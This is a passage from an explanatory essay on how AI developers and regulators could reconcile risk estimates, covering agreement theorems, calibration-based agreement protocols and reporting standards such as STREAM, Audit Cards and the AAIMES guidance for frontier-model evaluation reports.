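The parties could also try to bring their estimates together by talking before the test. People with a common prior will eventually agree if they keep announcing their estimates, but the original theorems don't show how long this takes. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, suspected that the conversation might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest people disagree so much. He found that it needn't be. For two people's estimates to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

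1 / (*δε*²)

Two people who share a prior can bring their estimates within 5 percentage points of each other, with a 90% chance of success, in about 4,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how much they know, and each message can be as short as two bits. If *N* people can all message one another directly, the bound is *N* times as large. Aaronson concludes that the length of the conversation is not a major barrier to agreement, so anyone who wants to explain disagreement should look again at why people have different priors.

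His paper also gives an example in which Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they have a common prior and trust each other's reasoning, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. A developer could use this to examine its own assumptions. If it doesn't expect the regulator to adopt its 2% estimate after hearing it, it must believe that they have different priors or that the regulator doesn't trust its reasoning.

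Recent work replaces the common prior with a requirement that parties can check against a record. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger condition called *conversation calibration*. Each party's forecasts must also be calibrated among the cases where the other party had just announced a particular number. If the regulator says 40% and the developer replies 10%, about 10% of such cases should be dangerous.

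When both parties meet this condition over enough cases, their forecasts come within *ε* of each other in all but a fraction *δ* of the cases, after at most 1/(*δε*²) rounds of conversation per case. This matches Aaronson's rate. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than the ones either started with. If they announce only the action they prefer, and settle for actions that each considers within *ε* of the best, the limit falls to 1/(*δε*) rounds. With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.1, that is 200 rounds instead of 4,000.

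Calibration can replace a common prior because it requires both parties' forecasts to match the same outcomes. If a developer gave every model in a long series a 2% probability of danger and a regulator gave the same models 40%, at most one of them could be calibrated. The other would have to change its forecasts to become calibrated.

The procedure requires the parties to face many cases and learn the truth after each one. That assumption suits weather forecasts or medical diagnoses better than AI safety, because developers release few frontier models and nobody may ever learn whether a particular one was dangerous. The procedure would work better for questions with quick answers, such as whether testers will find a jailbreak this week. However, a developer that is well calibrated on those questions might still be badly wrong about catastrophes.

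*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows why exchanging probabilities can be better than exchanging decisions. In one mathematical example, Alice and Bob must say whether something is true. Alice's first piece of evidence can raise the probability from 50% to 70%, and Bob's evidence can then lower it to 55%. Alice also holds a second piece, which she can interpret only if she knows Bob's, and it can lower the probability to 45%. If they announce only "true" or "false", both say "true". Alice can't tell that Bob's evidence pointed the other way, so they settle on "true" even though their combined evidence makes "false" more likely. If Bob announces 55% instead, Alice works out what he has seen and changes her answer. Across all possible combinations of evidence, exchanging only decisions leads them to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

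In another experiment, AI agents could each see only part of a maze. Language models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that stated only their next move, because the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Correcting the probabilities with data on past errors consistently improved the results. A regulator could correct a developer's forecasts in a similar way. If events that the developer had given a 2% chance happened 8% of the time, the regulator could read the next "2%" as 8%. But the agents in the maze shared a goal, whereas a developer that knew about the correction might adjust its forecasts to defeat it.

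Even calibrated parties can agree without combining what they know, as in the earlier example of a safeguard that works only if its version matches the model's. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify a condition that prevents this. Roughly, if the parties' combined information would predict better than a constant guess, at least one party's information alone must also do slightly better than that guess. The safeguard example violates this condition because knowing only one of the versions doesn't help predict whether the safeguard works.

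Agreement can also be short-lived. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives cases in which two parties exchanging estimates agree on the best action within two rounds but would change their minds if they continued. A lasting agreement can take exponentially more communication than telling each other what they have seen. Exchanging estimates is therefore most useful for information that the parties can't easily share, such as trade secrets or an expert's intuition.

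### What reporting standards ask for

Three recent standards set out what evaluators should include in a report. STREAM is the most detailed, with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out, who paid for it and what access the auditors had. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, gives general advice from the AAIMES Network, a network of government bodies that evaluate AI.

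| Item | Audit Cards | STREAM | AAIMES guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the test misses dangerous models, or a likelihood ratio | Not among its main headings | Not in its checklist | No |
| Score ranges that would show danger or safety, and whether evaluators set them in advance | Not among its main headings | Yes | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not among its main headings | Yes, and whether the developer registered them in advance | No |
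| Forecasts | Not among its main headings | Yes, for the next three to six months | No |
| Disagreements about what the results mean | Not among its main headings | Yes | No |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | Not in its checklist | Yes |

STREAM comes closest to what parties with different priors need. Its "rule out" range expresses in words that dangerous models rarely score so low. But one reader might take "strong evidence" to mean a likelihood ratio of 0.3, and another 0.03. After a pass, the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous would be 17% with the first ratio and 2% with the second.

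The AAIMES Network asks evaluators for confidence intervals. In its example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval is useful for showing how much the score might vary on similar questions, but it doesn't show how often a dangerous model would score in that range.

Evaluators asked for a miss rate often have no sound way to estimate it, but they could say so, or give the range they consider plausible and explain why. McCaslin and colleagues and the AAIMES Network both allow evaluators to keep dangerous details out of public reports and share them with a trusted body, but a miss rate alone would seldom be dangerous.

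Developers have often left out even items that the standards cover. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 of STREAM's criteria. One or more reports met each of 16 criteria at least partly, but none met the other seven. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what some of the more open developers volunteered, not how well anyone follows the standard today.

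A true score can be hard to interpret without comparisons. The Gemini report compared the model's results with earlier Gemini models' results, but not with human experts' results. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model had outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine headings, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limits of their findings (1.30) and lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how developers chose and paid the auditors. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 laws, company policies and other guidelines on AI. Only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources.
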